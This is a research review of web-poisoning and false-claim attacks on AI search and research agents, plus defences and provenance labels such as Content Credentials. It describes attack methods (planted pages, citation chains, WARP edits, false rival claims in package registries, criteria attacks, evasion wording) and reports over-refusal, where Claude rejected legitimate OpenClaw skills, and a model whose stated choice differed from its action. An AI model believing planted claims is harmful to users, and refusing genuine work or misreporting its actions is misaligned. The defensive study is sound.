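Overall attack success rates in SearchGEO ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as apparently coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4 mini (0.8%) searched little and seems to have relied mostly on its training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most, averaging 4.9 searches per case, but attacks on it still succeeded 9.1% of the time.

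These rates don't capture all of the attackers' influence. Chen and colleagues also scored how far each answer moved towards the attacker's goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the attack with a citation chain failed to win a recommendation, the answer still moved by at least 0.3 in 15.0% of cases.

### Separate sources and repeated ones

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted pages on Gemini 3 Flash. Repeating the same forged authority two or three times made little difference. Adding sources of different types raised the success rate from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. One attacker had written all three pages, so in theory the second and third should have added nothing.

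This looks like the opposite of what Schuster and colleagues found, since a second copy of a table from the same social media account moved their models nearly as much as a copy from a second account did. But the designs differ in several ways:

- Schuster and colleagues showed each model two conflicting tables and nothing else, so one copy turned an even contest into two against one. In SearchGEO, even three copies had to compete with seven genuine results.
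- They measured changes in the probability of an answer. Chen and colleagues recorded only whether the agent recommended the product, so repetition could have shifted Gemini's probabilities without changing its recommendation.
- Their two accounts supplied identical tables. The separate sources in SearchGEO also had different text and came in different formats, such as a news article and a forum thread, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the number of sources.
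- They tested 13 older models, while the SearchGEO result comes from one newer model and 44 queries.

The two results are therefore compatible, and Zhu and colleagues' results fall between them. In their open-source agents, a single false document raised the adoption rate from 0% to 54.7%, and the rate never exceeded 61.0% with up to five documents. In Google's Gemini Deep Research, the rate doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then levelled off.

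This limits how much removing duplicates can help. It would stop an attacker who posts one text a hundred times, but not one who has a language model write three different articles. To guard against the second attacker, the agent needs evidence that the sources are separate organisations, or a mention of the product from a source it had reason to trust before the search.

### The cost of caution

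Every product promoted in SearchGEO's main test was invented, so a model could score a perfect 0.0% by recommending only brands it already knew. Such a model would be little help to someone asking about a genuine new product. The main test couldn't detect such false rejections, but a small side test did.

Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini to recommend a "skill", or add-on, for OpenClaw, a real open-source AI assistant. The ten scenarios involved sensitive tasks such as handling payroll or booking travel. With only genuine search results, Claude gave no useful answer in any scenario, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or a suitable skill was a legitimate option. GPT-5.4 mini gave a sensible answer every time. When the researchers planted three pages promoting a fake skill, Claude refused all ten times, while GPT-5.4 mini accepted the skill all ten times and printed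 the command to install it.

Claude's refusals depended on the stakes and the product. When the researchers changed four scenarios so that the skill would only read information, Claude no longer denied that the product was legitimate, though it still usually gave no useful answer. It also made no false rejections in three scenarios with another assistant, Hermes Agent, or in eight with ordinary developer tools. The test is too small to give a general rate of false rejection, but it shows that a low attack success rate can come partly from refusing genuine things, so reports should give both rates.

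### Why the benchmarks disagree

One false article lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 47 points in the Synthetic Web, but GPT-5.4 mini endorsed only two of 264 planted products in SearchGEO. The difference in models may explain part of the gap, since Shah and Ozgur tested only OpenAI models in the Synthetic Web, none newer than GPT-5. It can't be the main explanation, because newer models have done just as badly on a similar task.

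That task comes from *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 questions whose answers an agent must piece together from records such as ledgers and shipping logs. One question asks which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. No true document names the supplier. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking summary that named the wrong one:

| Model | Accuracy without the false summary | Accuracy with it |
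|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Flash** | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| **MiMo v2.5** | 82.0% | 1.0% |

Unlike in the Synthetic Web, the agents searched less once the false summary was added. GPT-5.4's average fell from 7.1 searches to 4.5. It found at least one true record in every case, but it found a complete set in only 16 cases, down from 45.

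The results seem to disagree mostly because the questions differ in kind. The Synthetic Web and *DRNOISE* use questions about a specific fact that the model can't know in advance, and the false page answers them directly. SearchGEO uses requests for advice on familiar subjects, such as which VPN to use. The model has prior knowledge of these subjects, at least seven of the ten results are genuine, and many of them answer the question as directly as the planted page does.

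Further tests on GPT-5.4 support this explanation. When *DRNOISE* replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer outright, accuracy with the false summary present rose from 12% to 63%. When the model was given all the records at once and had nothing to search for, accuracy reached 91%. The model could work out the truth from the evidence, but when it had to search, it usually stopped before it had collected enough.

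Differences in scoring also widen the apparent gap. The Synthetic Web counts every wrong answer, including mistakes unrelated to the false article, while SearchGEO counts only recommendations of the planted product.

The position of the false page in the results probably matters less. Shah and Ozgur suggest that their agents relied too heavily on the top result, but they didn't test the same article lower down. Chen and colleagues moved their pages between the top, middle and bottom of the list and found no significant difference. With only 44 queries per position, they could have missed a modest effect, but Zhu and colleagues also found little difference, with 66.2% of reports adopting the false conclusion when it appeared at the front of the list and 64.5% when it appeared at the back.

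In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, 40.5% of reports adopted a false page's conclusion when the agent read the page at the start of its research, compared with 85.5% when it read the page just before writing the report. An agent that reads a claim early has more chances to find something that contradicts it.

False breaking news resembles the harder benchmarks. In the first hours after someone forges a minister's resignation letter, no ministry has yet published a page saying that the minister is still in office, so the forgery may be the only direct answer to whether the minister has resigned. An agent should be more suspicious of a direct answer then than when established sources also address the question.

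All of these experiments also ensure that the agent can find the planted page, which a real attacker has to arrange. This may not be very hard. *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a November survey by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes an attack called WARP that changes about 13 words on a popular page that users can edit. Agents then retrieved the page in 57% to 76% of research runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. None of the 34 studies in the survey tested a commercial product from planted web page to final answer. Zhu and colleagues came close with Gemini Deep Research, but they supplied the false documents as local files while the product searched the web as usual.

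### Results on newer models

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten models in September, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents answered 120 shopping queries using 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted pages promoting fake brands. The researchers wrote the planted pages in three versions. The first only asserted the claim, the second worked it into a buying guide or review, and the third backed it with invented ratings, certifications and reports. The number of pages stayed the same, so only the presentation changed.

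When they saw a planted page, the ten models recommended a fake brand 43% of the time on average with the bare assertion and 51% with the invented backing. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 29.7% to 51.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 33.3% to 46.8%, while Kimi K3 stayed at about 36%. So Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score in SearchGEO doesn't carry over to a newer model from the same developer on a different task. Shopping may be especially hard because unfamiliar brands are normal there. In SearchGEO, too, the attack with a citation chain succeeded in 65.7% of cases on consumer technology but 18.2% on finance.

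*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (October 2026), a study of planted claims in online listings, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the claim at face value in at least 70% of their responses in every product category. Only Opus 4.8 noticeably detected the manipulation, once describing a sentence as reading "like an injected marketing claim". With beauty products, it checked the claim in 60% of responses, because every listing included a full list of ingredients. This suggests that agents check more when the evidence is in front of them, which is an argument for showing them the results of provenance checks too.

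### How far prompts and fact-checks help

The cheapest defence is to warn the agent in its prompt. The prompt in SearchGEO, based on guidance from the security organisation OWASP, ranks types of evidence, requires two or three independent sources for a claim, and tells the agent to treat web content as potentially hostile. Other researchers have used similar warnings:

| Experiment | Model | Fooled without the warning | Fooled with it |
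|---|---|---|---|
| **Chen and colleagues, all attacks** | Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% |
| | MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% |
| **Bi and colleagues, claims with invented backing** | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| | Kimi K3 | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| ***DRNOISE*, questions the model could otherwise answer** | GPT-5.4 | 84.0% | 69.1% |

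The warnings helped in every row, but by very different amounts. A rule that requires two or three independent sources is also weak against an attacker who supplies three. With the warning, that attack still succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 54.5% of the time, down from 72.7%, and the citation chain attack succeeded slightly more often than before. The surrounding software also matters. Running Gemini 3 Flash in OpenClaw's default set-up raised the success rate of a single forged authority from 27.3% to 59.1%, while the same set-up made the other two models safer.

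In Bi and colleagues' experiment, the warning also increased token use by 24.5% on average and made all ten models' answers less useful, by up to 0.27 points on a two-point scale. Even with the warning, only 17% of agents looked for independent evidence about the fake brand and opened a new page that provided it, up from about 2% without the warning.

More specific instructions worked better in *DRNOISE*. Telling GPT-5.4 to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised its accuracy from 12% to 67%, while a general instruction to verify raised it to 28%. But the researchers knew what the attack looked like when they wrote the specific instruction, and a developer usually wouldn't.

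Fact-checking gives the agent new information instead of advice. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) tested how much this could help by giving 19 models 60 misleading documents, one at a time, and asking whether to include each in a summary for the user. The documents covered topics such as fake charities, financial fraud and useless products. On average, the models included 88.6% of the documents. Adding a sentence that refuted the document's claim reduced this to about 39%, adding a critical description of its source reduced it to about 15%, and adding both reduced it to about 5%.

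Describing the source thus helped more than refuting the claim, which is encouraging for any policy based on who is speaking. But these figures are close to a best case. Schlichtkrull supplied a correct fact-check and a relevant warning every time, whereas the automated systems he cites verify only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly. All 60 documents were also misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. And some frauds work because they reach people before fact-checkers can respond. The models passed along nearly all of the fake charity appeals, and people give most immediately after a disaster, before anyone has looked into the appeals.

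Misleading pages can also fool an agent assigned to check them. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent review each finished report claim by claim, using the same search results as the first. On one of their two open-source systems, this cut the adoption of false conclusions from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 20–58%. For one model, combining the review with a warning prompt worked less well than either defence alone, possibly because the reviewer found the false documents again and believed them. Yet when asked about each document separately, five models had each judged all of them misleading. A reviewer would do better with evidence that the attacker can't influence, such as the named institution's own website.

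Some manipulation uses only true information. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted factual documents that each answered a slightly different question from the one the agent was given. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. Every document would have passed a fact-check, and signatures from reliable publishers would have made them more convincing.

Luo and colleagues tested an attack that changes how an agent compares products. Their planted pages introduced a made-up measure of quality on which the attacker's product did well. The study covered several attacks and defences in 3,520 research runs, and this attack made the product the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. Detectors for hidden instructions failed against it, and telling the agent to verify its sources made the reports less useful. Tagging material with its origin, without any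 cryptography, kept the reports useful, but attackers could get around the tags by spreading the planted content over several sites.

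## Experiments on how agents and people respond to signatures and source labels

Luo and colleagues tested origin tags that carried no cryptographic proof. A few experiments have tested how models respond to signatures and other information about a source, and more have tested how people respond.

### A signed lie about a competitor

The most direct test involves software packages, which agents often choose and install for programmers. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck and colleagues showed an agent two competing packages, each with a few facts from the registry and a description by its publisher. In one pair, connreef had 4.21 million weekly downloads and a release from August 2026, while poolwarden had 61,000 downloads and a release from June 2025. But poolwarden's publisher falsely described it as "the maintained successor to connreef" and said connreef was frozen. The agent installed poolwarden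 despite the registry facts.

The publisher in this attack uses its own account, hides nothing and gives the agent no instructions. Louck and colleagues built 24 such pairs in the style of four real registries. They ran each pair in three versions that varied how strongly the registry's facts favoured the honest package, making 72 trials. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package in all 72, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b chose it in 59. In a related set of 180 trials without the false sentence, neither model made a mistake.

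When the models had to call an installation tool instead of just naming a package, gpt-oss-120b picked the attacker's package in 58 trials, Claude Opus 5 in 43 and GPT-5.5 in none. The total for gpt-oss-120b was almost the same when it only named a package, but its stated choice differed from its action in about a quarter of the trials.

The researchers then attached a valid signature tying the package to its publisher. The attack still succeeded in 69 of 72 trials, compared with 72 of 72 without the signature, a difference that could be chance. In 36 of the 72 replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Louck and colleagues don't name the model in this test, but the result without a signature matches Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's and not gpt-oss-120b's.

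The test shows that a signature doesn't protect the agent from this attack. The test can't show whether a signature makes a lie more persuasive, because the lie already worked every time without one. The 36 replies suggest that a signature might, at least for a model that would otherwise have had doubts. The signature should only have made the model surer that poolwarden's publisher wrote the sentence, not that the sentence was true.

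The false claims had much less effect when a number determined the right choice. When Louck and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between shop listings by their star ratings, false claims changed at most 7% of its choices. But even with a clear criterion, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often failed. When told to pick the package with the more recent release date, it picked the wrong one in 45 of 72 trials. In one reply it quoted both dates correctly, then chose the older package because its description called it the maintained successor.

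### The standing rule

Finding out whether connreef really is frozen would require knowing its maintainers' plans, which no registry records. Louck and colleagues therefore check something easier, which is whether poolwarden's publisher has standing to make claims about connreef at all. Their rule is:

```
ADMISSIBLE(s, u, p, v) = true    if s = u
                         true    if s is in AUTHORITY(p)
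                         false   otherwise
```

Here s is the speaker, u is the subject of the claim, p is the property claimed, and v is its claimed value. AUTHORITY(p) is the set of parties the registry has designated to make claims about p for any subject. A publisher may therefore describe its own package, and the registry may mark any package as deprecated.

For the false sentence, s is poolwarden, u is connreef, p is connreef's maintenance status and v is "frozen upstream". Poolwarden isn't connreef, and nobody has designated it to announce other packages' status, so the rule returns false. The rest of poolwarden's description is about poolwarden and passes. The rule doesn't use v, so it would reject the sentence even if connreef had been frozen.

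The rule is a simple lookup, but applying it to a marketing description first requires identifying s, u, p and v. The registry supplies s because it records which account published each description. Louck and colleagues used a separate language model, GLM-5.3, to find claims about other packages. If the model finds one, their software deletes the sentence containing it and asks the agent to choose again.

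### Why naming the speaker didn't help

Deleting text is a drastic step, and it would be simpler to tell the model who is speaking and let it decide. This would also restore the distinction that authorization logics draw between what somebody said and what is true. Louck and colleagues tried several versions on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, along with 353 honest pairs of packages to see what each version would disrupt:

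| What the agent saw | Attack succeeded | Honest choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Each description attributed to its publisher** | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| **The same, with a warning that nobody had checked the descriptions** | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| **The false sentence marked as unverified, with an instruction not to decide by it** | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| **The false sentence removed** | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
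| **Both descriptions removed** | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

(The figures for marking and removing the sentence are closer than they should be, because the researchers reread the replies for the second and not the first. On the original reading, removal changed 1.7% of honest choices.)

Attribution alone had no effect. The model would repeat that one package's documentation "explicitly states" that the other had been retired, then treat the retirement as a fact. The third version worked much better, but three failures remained. The note had to be in the registry's voice, and in one of those failures the model mistook it for an official warning about the honest package, which gave the attacker some of the registry's authority.

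If a developer places a validator's result beside the text of a web page, the model may read a line such as "signature valid" as an endorsement of everything near it, although the line applies only to the file. It would be safer for the agent's software to act on the result itself, for example by withholding a claim from the model until the software has checked the speaker's standing.

### What removal achieved and what it cost

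Removing the sentence left one successful attack out of 59 on gpt-oss-120b and none out of 72 on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It changed 0.9% and 2.6% of the models' honest choices, respectively. Louck and colleagues read all 12 of the changed choices and judged four worse, six neutral and two better.

These rates are low partly because the software seldom removed anything. When it did cut an honest description, it left only 28% of the text on gpt-oss-120b and 42% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. About half of the removed text was publishers describing their own packages, and an honest publisher could reasonably object to losing it. Removing text only when the standing check finds a claim about a rival largely avoids this problem, because the check flagged just six of 645 natural pairs of packages and products.

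Louck and colleagues compared this combination with two published defences. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from, and AttriGuard estimates how much a piece of text influenced the agent's decision.

| Defence | Attacks stopped, of 131 | Honest choices changed, of 348 |
|---|---|---|
| **Standing check, then removing the sentence** | 130 | 0 |
| **Removing every description** | 131 | 40 |
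| **AttriGuard** | 7 | 24 |
| **CaMeL, trusting nothing from the search** | 131 | 348 |
| **CaMeL, trusting a package name that comes from its own publisher** | 0 | 0 |

They warn against reading this as a ranking, since the other two defences target different attacks. CaMeL's strict policy stopped every attack by refusing every task. Its policy of trusting publishers on their own package names stopped none, because every name did come from its publisher. An agent that checked only for valid signatures would have the same weakness.

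The results held up less well on 13 further models. The attack succeeded in 426 of 840 trials, with rates from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 87.5% for Mistral Nemo, and removing the sentence reduced the successes to 44. Some of those don't count against the defence, because 28 attacks succeeded even with the whole description removed, when the model must have had other reasons for its choice. The researchers had predicted that the attack would still work without the sentence on at most one of the 13 models, but it did on seven.

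An attacker who knows about the check can try to word a false claim to evade it. Attributing the claim to an unnamed third party didn't work, because the publisher still repeats it. Louck and colleagues also had a model write evasive wordings based on how the check worked. Nearly all of them passed, but they were so vague that they changed only six of 348 choices.

### Attacks and true statements that the rule gets wrong

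The rule doesn't catch two published attacks. ToolHijacker, which Louck and colleagues consider the strongest in this setting, optimises what a publisher writes about its own tool. The speaker and the subject are the same, so every sentence passes. Criteria Attack plants criteria for choosing, much like the made-up quality measure in Luo and colleagues' study. A statement such as "good packages have few releases" isn't about either package, so the rule has no subject to check.

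The rule can also reject true and useful statements. If a programmer warned in one package's description that another package had a security hole, the check would remove the warning unless the registry had listed that programmer or their security team in AUTHORITY for such claims. Somebody has to draw up these lists and settle disputes about them.

This problem would be much worse on the open web. In the Pradhan case, AFP is neither the minister nor a body designated to speak for him. An agent that applied the rule literally would discard AFP's correct report, along with most journalism, and accept a minister's false denial because he was speaking about himself. The rule suits claims that one party has the authority to settle, and claims by competitors about each other. For news reports, an agent needs to estimate how often the reporter is right.

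Outside a registry, the agent also has to find out who the speaker s is. A registry records the publisher's account, but a web page often lacks this information, so a signature could help by identifying the speaker. The agent would still use the rule for the rest of the decision.

### What happens when only the source's authority changes

Louck and colleagues tested one kind of false claim. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines more generally whether a model acts differently when the same statement comes from a source with more or less authority.

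The researchers wrote or adapted 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose its next action, such as exchanging an item for a customer. Each task already contained enough trusted evidence to determine the right action. They then added one statement, labeled either as trusted and current or as untrusted and external, and kept everything else the same. They tested five open-weight models on three decisions in each task (which tool to use and two of the details to give it).

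Changing the source of the added statement from trusted to untrusted changed 5.4% of decisions when the statement contradicted the right answer and 1.7% when it supported the right answer. The difference makes sense, because a supporting statement adds little to an answer the model would probably give anyway.

It is tempting to conclude from 5.4% that the models barely notice authority, but a low rate can mean quite different things. A model might ignore the contradicting statement whoever makes it, or it might be misled by it whoever makes it. The error rates help to tell these apart:

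| Model | Decisions that changed with the source | Errors with no added statement | Errors with an untrusted contradiction | Errors with a trusted contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | 0.8% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 1.2% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| **Mistral-Small-3.2-24B** | 1.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 8.3% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| **DeepSeek-V2-Lite** | 15.0% | 20.5% | 28.1% | 31.7% |

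The two Qwen models have similarly low rates in the first column. But the contradiction made almost no difference to Qwen3-4B, while it tripled Qwen3-30B's errors even when the source was untrusted. Llama-3.3-70B's much higher rate is mostly a good sign, because the model was often swayed by a contradiction from a trusted source but largely disregarded one from an untrusted source. Some of its "errors" in the trusted case arguably aren't errors, since two trusted sources then disagreed. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's high rate is harder to attribute to good judgement, because the model made many mistakes in every condition.

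Good evidence can also hide a model's reliance on bad evidence. In one task, a traveller had asked for two bags, but an outdated record listed a preference for four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers deleted the traveller's current request, it chose four, and when they deleted the old record as well, it went back to two. In 2.4% of such comparisons, unauthorised material caused an error only after some of the good evidence was removed. A browsing agent could easily lose good evidence in the same way when a ministry's website is down.

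The models' internal probabilities show the same partial influence. A contradicting statement labeled trusted lowered their support for the right answer by 2.08 on a log-odds scale, and one labeled untrusted lowered it by 1.10. The untrusted label roughly halved the statement's effect, but under the task's rules the statement should have had no effect.

Stating in the prompt which sources had authority reduced errors caused by untrusted contradictions from 14.9% to 9.5%. Most of the reduction came from Mistral-Small, whose error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite didn't improve.

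Liao and colleagues chose tasks that mix good and bad evidence, so their figures don't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. Their source marker was also just a line of text in the prompt, and a model that responds to the word "untrusted" may respond differently to a certificate chain or an unfamiliar signer's name.

### Do provenance labels help people tell true from false?

Much more of the evidence on Content Credentials comes from studies of people than of agents. It is relevant to browsing agents because most of them report to a person, who has to make sense of any provenance information in the answer.

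The largest experiment is by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, presented at the social media conference ICWSM in 2026. They showed 6,114 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Norway previews of news articles from their own country. The previews in each country came from one outlet with a high trust rating and one with a low rating, such as BBC News and *The Sun* in the United Kingdom. The picture in each preview had no label, a Content Credentials logo, a label with the source, date and place, or a full label that also described how the picture had been checked and edited.

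More detailed labels raised trust in the outlet more. On a seven-point scale, the logo alone raised it by 0.13 points, the medium label by 0.29 and the full label by 0.50. Each step up in detail raised trust slightly more for the less trusted outlets than for the others.

The study can't show whether this extra trust was deserved. All the pictures were genuine stock or editorial images, so a label that made people believe everything would have produced the same result. When the researchers couldn't find information about a picture, they made it up, and they used placeholder text for the edits. The labels raised participants' trust even though participants had no way of checking these details.

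They also rated how much they trusted the outlet's information in general, not only the picture. An outlet's openness about its pictures may be weak evidence that it is careful in other ways. But a label showing where a stock photograph came from shouldn't much change anyone's belief in the article beneath it.

An older experiment, reported in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023), did include false material. In it, 595 people in the United States and the United Kingdom saw a mock Twitter feed with nine pictures and videos, mostly from the archives of the fact-checking site Snopes. They rated a claim about each item on a five-point scale, then saw the same feed with C2PA-style provenance information and rated the claims again.

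The provenance information helped most with composites, which somebody had made by combining two or more pictures. All the claims about these were false, and belief in them fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points once people could see the originals. For some participants, the researchers also marked certain items as having incomplete provenance (an edit was missing from the record) or invalid provenance (somebody had tampered with the record):

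| Provenance shown | Change in belief in true claims | Change in belief in false claims | Change in the gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intact, with no problems anywhere in the feed** | +0.02 | −0.35 | +0.37 |
| **Intact, with problems on other items** | +0.20 | −0.25 | +0.45 |
| **Incomplete** | −0.45 | −0.86 | +0.41 |
| **Invalid** | −1.24 | −0.57 | −0.67 |

The last column, the first change minus the second, shows whether people got better at telling true claims from false ones. They did with both intact and incomplete provenance, but with incomplete provenance this was only because their belief in all the claims fell, and fell more for the false ones. Invalid provenance made them worse, because their belief in the true claims fell more than twice as much as their belief in the false ones. The rows involve different pictures, with few of each kind, so the differences between rows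 are less certain than the changes within them.

Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the provenance record with the credibility of the content. This could lead people to disbelieve genuine content, because records fail for innocent reasons. For example, readers might disbelieve the Arizona election image, a genuine file that stopped validating in tests by Golaszewski and colleagues. Participants in Feng's study had no explanation of what "incomplete" and "invalid" meant, but an agent could supply one. Instead of repeating the word "invalid", it could explain that a certificate had expired and that this is no reason to think anyone altered the picture.

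### What people infer from a missing label

Labels can also change how people see unlabeled content. Two recent experiments tested this with labels for AI-generated images, which platforms often base on Content Credentials.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 people in Germany 12 Instagram-style posts, half real photographs and half images made or altered with AI. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, and a third group saw no labels. People's belief that the pictured event had happened fell by about 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1, when an image was labelled. It made no difference whether the label was "AI-generated" or "Misleading", so people seem to have treated either one as a general warning. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.019.

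Bayes' rule would justify a larger rise for someone who knew how the researchers had chosen the posts. Before seeing any labels, that person would give each picture a 50% chance of being real. Once labels had identified three pictures as AI images, six of the remaining nine were real, or 67%. The participants didn't know these numbers, and on a real platform the labels might cover far fewer of the AI images. The observed rise was clear only for real photographs (0.024). For unlabelled AI images it was 0.011, too small to distinguish from chance.

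In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 participants to rate true and false claims paired with either AI-generated or human-made images. AI labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, as regulators hope. But the labels also made people more hesitant to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Even a labelling system that works perfectly could therefore make people more likely to believe a false caption on a real photograph.

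Together with Feng and colleagues' results, this suggests that labels help people when the deception is in how a picture was made. They are of little use, and can mislead, when the deception is in the caption. A browsing agent could do better by checking separately whether a picture is what it appears to be and whether it supports the claim beside it.

### Agent tools that read Content Credentials

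As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have had a browsing agent read Content Credentials while judging evidence from the web. Louck and colleagues' signature test comes closest, but it used signed software packages and only one model, and the agent didn't have to search for anything.

Tools for such an experiment exist. *Give any website a WebMCP interface*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes some that use WebMCP, a way for a website to offer tools to an AI agent in the visitor's browser. One scans the pictures on a page for Content Credentials, and another decodes a single picture's manifest, including its editing history, stated author and signing certificate.

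Neither result amounts to a check, because the software reads the manifest without verifying the signature. Cloudflare adds the field "signatureVerified: false" to every result so that agents won't mistake reading the manifest for verifying the signature. It is unknown whether a model would pay attention to that field, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's response to attributed descriptions gives some reason to doubt it. The website's owner also decides whether to switch the tools on. An agent that suspects a site shouldn't rely on tools the site provides, and would do better to download the file and run its own validator.

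Cloudflare's demonstration page *Content Credentials, read by the browser agent* shows six AI-generated pictures, three of which are signed with a certificate Cloudflare made for the demonstration. An outside validator would report a valid signature from an untrusted issuer. Visitors can ask an agent which pictures have credentials, but the page contains no false claims for the agent to assess and reports no measurements. It demonstrates that an agent can obtain the contents of a manifest, but does not test whether this improves the agent's answers.

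*MM-VeriAgent* (2026) presents an agent that identifies different kinds of misinformation with tools that check text, look for signs of image manipulation, and compare a picture with the words around it. Its accuracy was 70.4% with all the tools, 67.2% without the image forensics, and 58.3% without the comparisons between picture and text. These results hint that credentials might add only a little if they worked like better image forensics. They could add more if the agent used the date and place in a manifest to test the caption, provided that the signature covers those fields.

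## Evidence from use: how each kind of trust has failed

Real-world incidents show which failures have happened, who noticed them, and how long correction took, but they don't give failure rates. Nobody can estimate f, the share of fakes that carry a good signature, because that would require counting all the fakes. The record is also skewed in both directions, because it omits forgers who gave up when a check would have exposed them as well as forgers who were never caught.

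### The Nikon camera that signed an AI-generated picture

On 27 August 2025, Nikon opened a service that let owners of one camera, the Z6III, add Content Credentials to their photographs. The company presented it as a way to protect news organisations and photographers from fabricated images. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that Adam Horshack, a Z6III owner, had found a way to make the camera sign pictures it hadn't taken.

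Horshack used the camera's overlay mode, an ordinary feature, and didn't have to steal a key or break any cryptography. In this mode, a photographer picks an existing raw file as the first exposure and takes a second on top of it. The camera signed the merged picture even when the first exposure had no credentials, and the result could consist mostly of that first exposure.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he then went further. He used AI to generate an image of a pug flying an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's raw format, and inserted it into a file from a second Z6III that had no credentials installed. After he passed the file through overlay mode, he had an exact digital copy of the image with a valid camera signature.

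| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **27 August 2025** | Nikon opens the service |
| **4 September** | The flaw becomes public |
| **5 September** | Nikon suspends the service |
| **22 September** | PetaPixel reports the signed AI image |
| **November** | Nikon revokes the camera's certificate |
| **2026** | A conforming validator still reports the forged image's signature as valid |

Nikon responded quickly, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) quotes its apology from the day after the first report. But the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates, so cameras that already had one kept it. Nikon later said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Golaszewski and colleagues date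 the revocation of Horshack's certificate to November, about two months after the flaw became public.

Even that didn't fully correct the problem, because the correction depended on software Nikon doesn't control. According to a column in heise online's *Photo news*, other checking sites continued to accept the forged images. An agent that learned about the flaw from the news in September 2025 would have been better informed than one that relied on its validator a year later.

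Revoking all the certificates also harmed honest photographers. Their pictures depended on the same batch, so a validator that honours the revocation may now reject them too. An agent that finds a revoked Nikon certificate from this period should stop treating the signature as evidence, without concluding that the photograph is fake.

### The Android phone that signed whatever it was given

The Nikon flaw was a mistake in one feature of one camera, on a service a few days old. The Android case is more serious because the product, the Pixel Camera app, had the highest security rating in C2PA's conformance programme. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced for Google in September that the app had reached this rating, Assurance Level 2.

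On 25 August 2026, Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated picture whose credentials identify it as an unedited photograph from that app. He had reported the weaknesses at least 90 days earlier. The attack works because of what the phone can and can't report about itself:

1. Before Google issues signing keys to a phone, its servers ask for a report on the phone's condition. The report covers whether the start-up software is locked, whether the system is the manufacturer's own, and whether the latest security update is installed.
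2. An attacker uses a software flaw to take full control of the phone after it has started. None of the three facts changes, so the report still looks clean and Google issues the keys.
3. The keys stay inside a secure chip, and the attacker can't copy them out.
4. The attacker doesn't need to. With full control of the phone, they can pass any file to the chip as if it came from the camera app, and the chip signs it.

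At the time, anyone could download a tool that took control of fully updated Pixel phones, and Buchanan tested it on two models. He had first used a hardware attack, which updates mostly can't fix on phones already sold. Google classified his report as "Won't fix (infeasible)", on the grounds that a real fix would require redesigning much of the operating system.

Buchanan also uploaded a signed video to YouTube, which displayed the notice "Captured with a camera". Google removed the notice within hours, apparently by hand, and he replaced the video with another. YouTube had derived the notice from the signature, so the notice added no further evidence, though an agent could easily have counted it separately.

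This case limits how much an agent can rely on a certificate's security level when setting f. The top level for a phone app describes how well the chip guards the key, and the forger here never touched the key. An agent shouldn't give a Pixel photograph an f as low as a secure server's just because of its security level.

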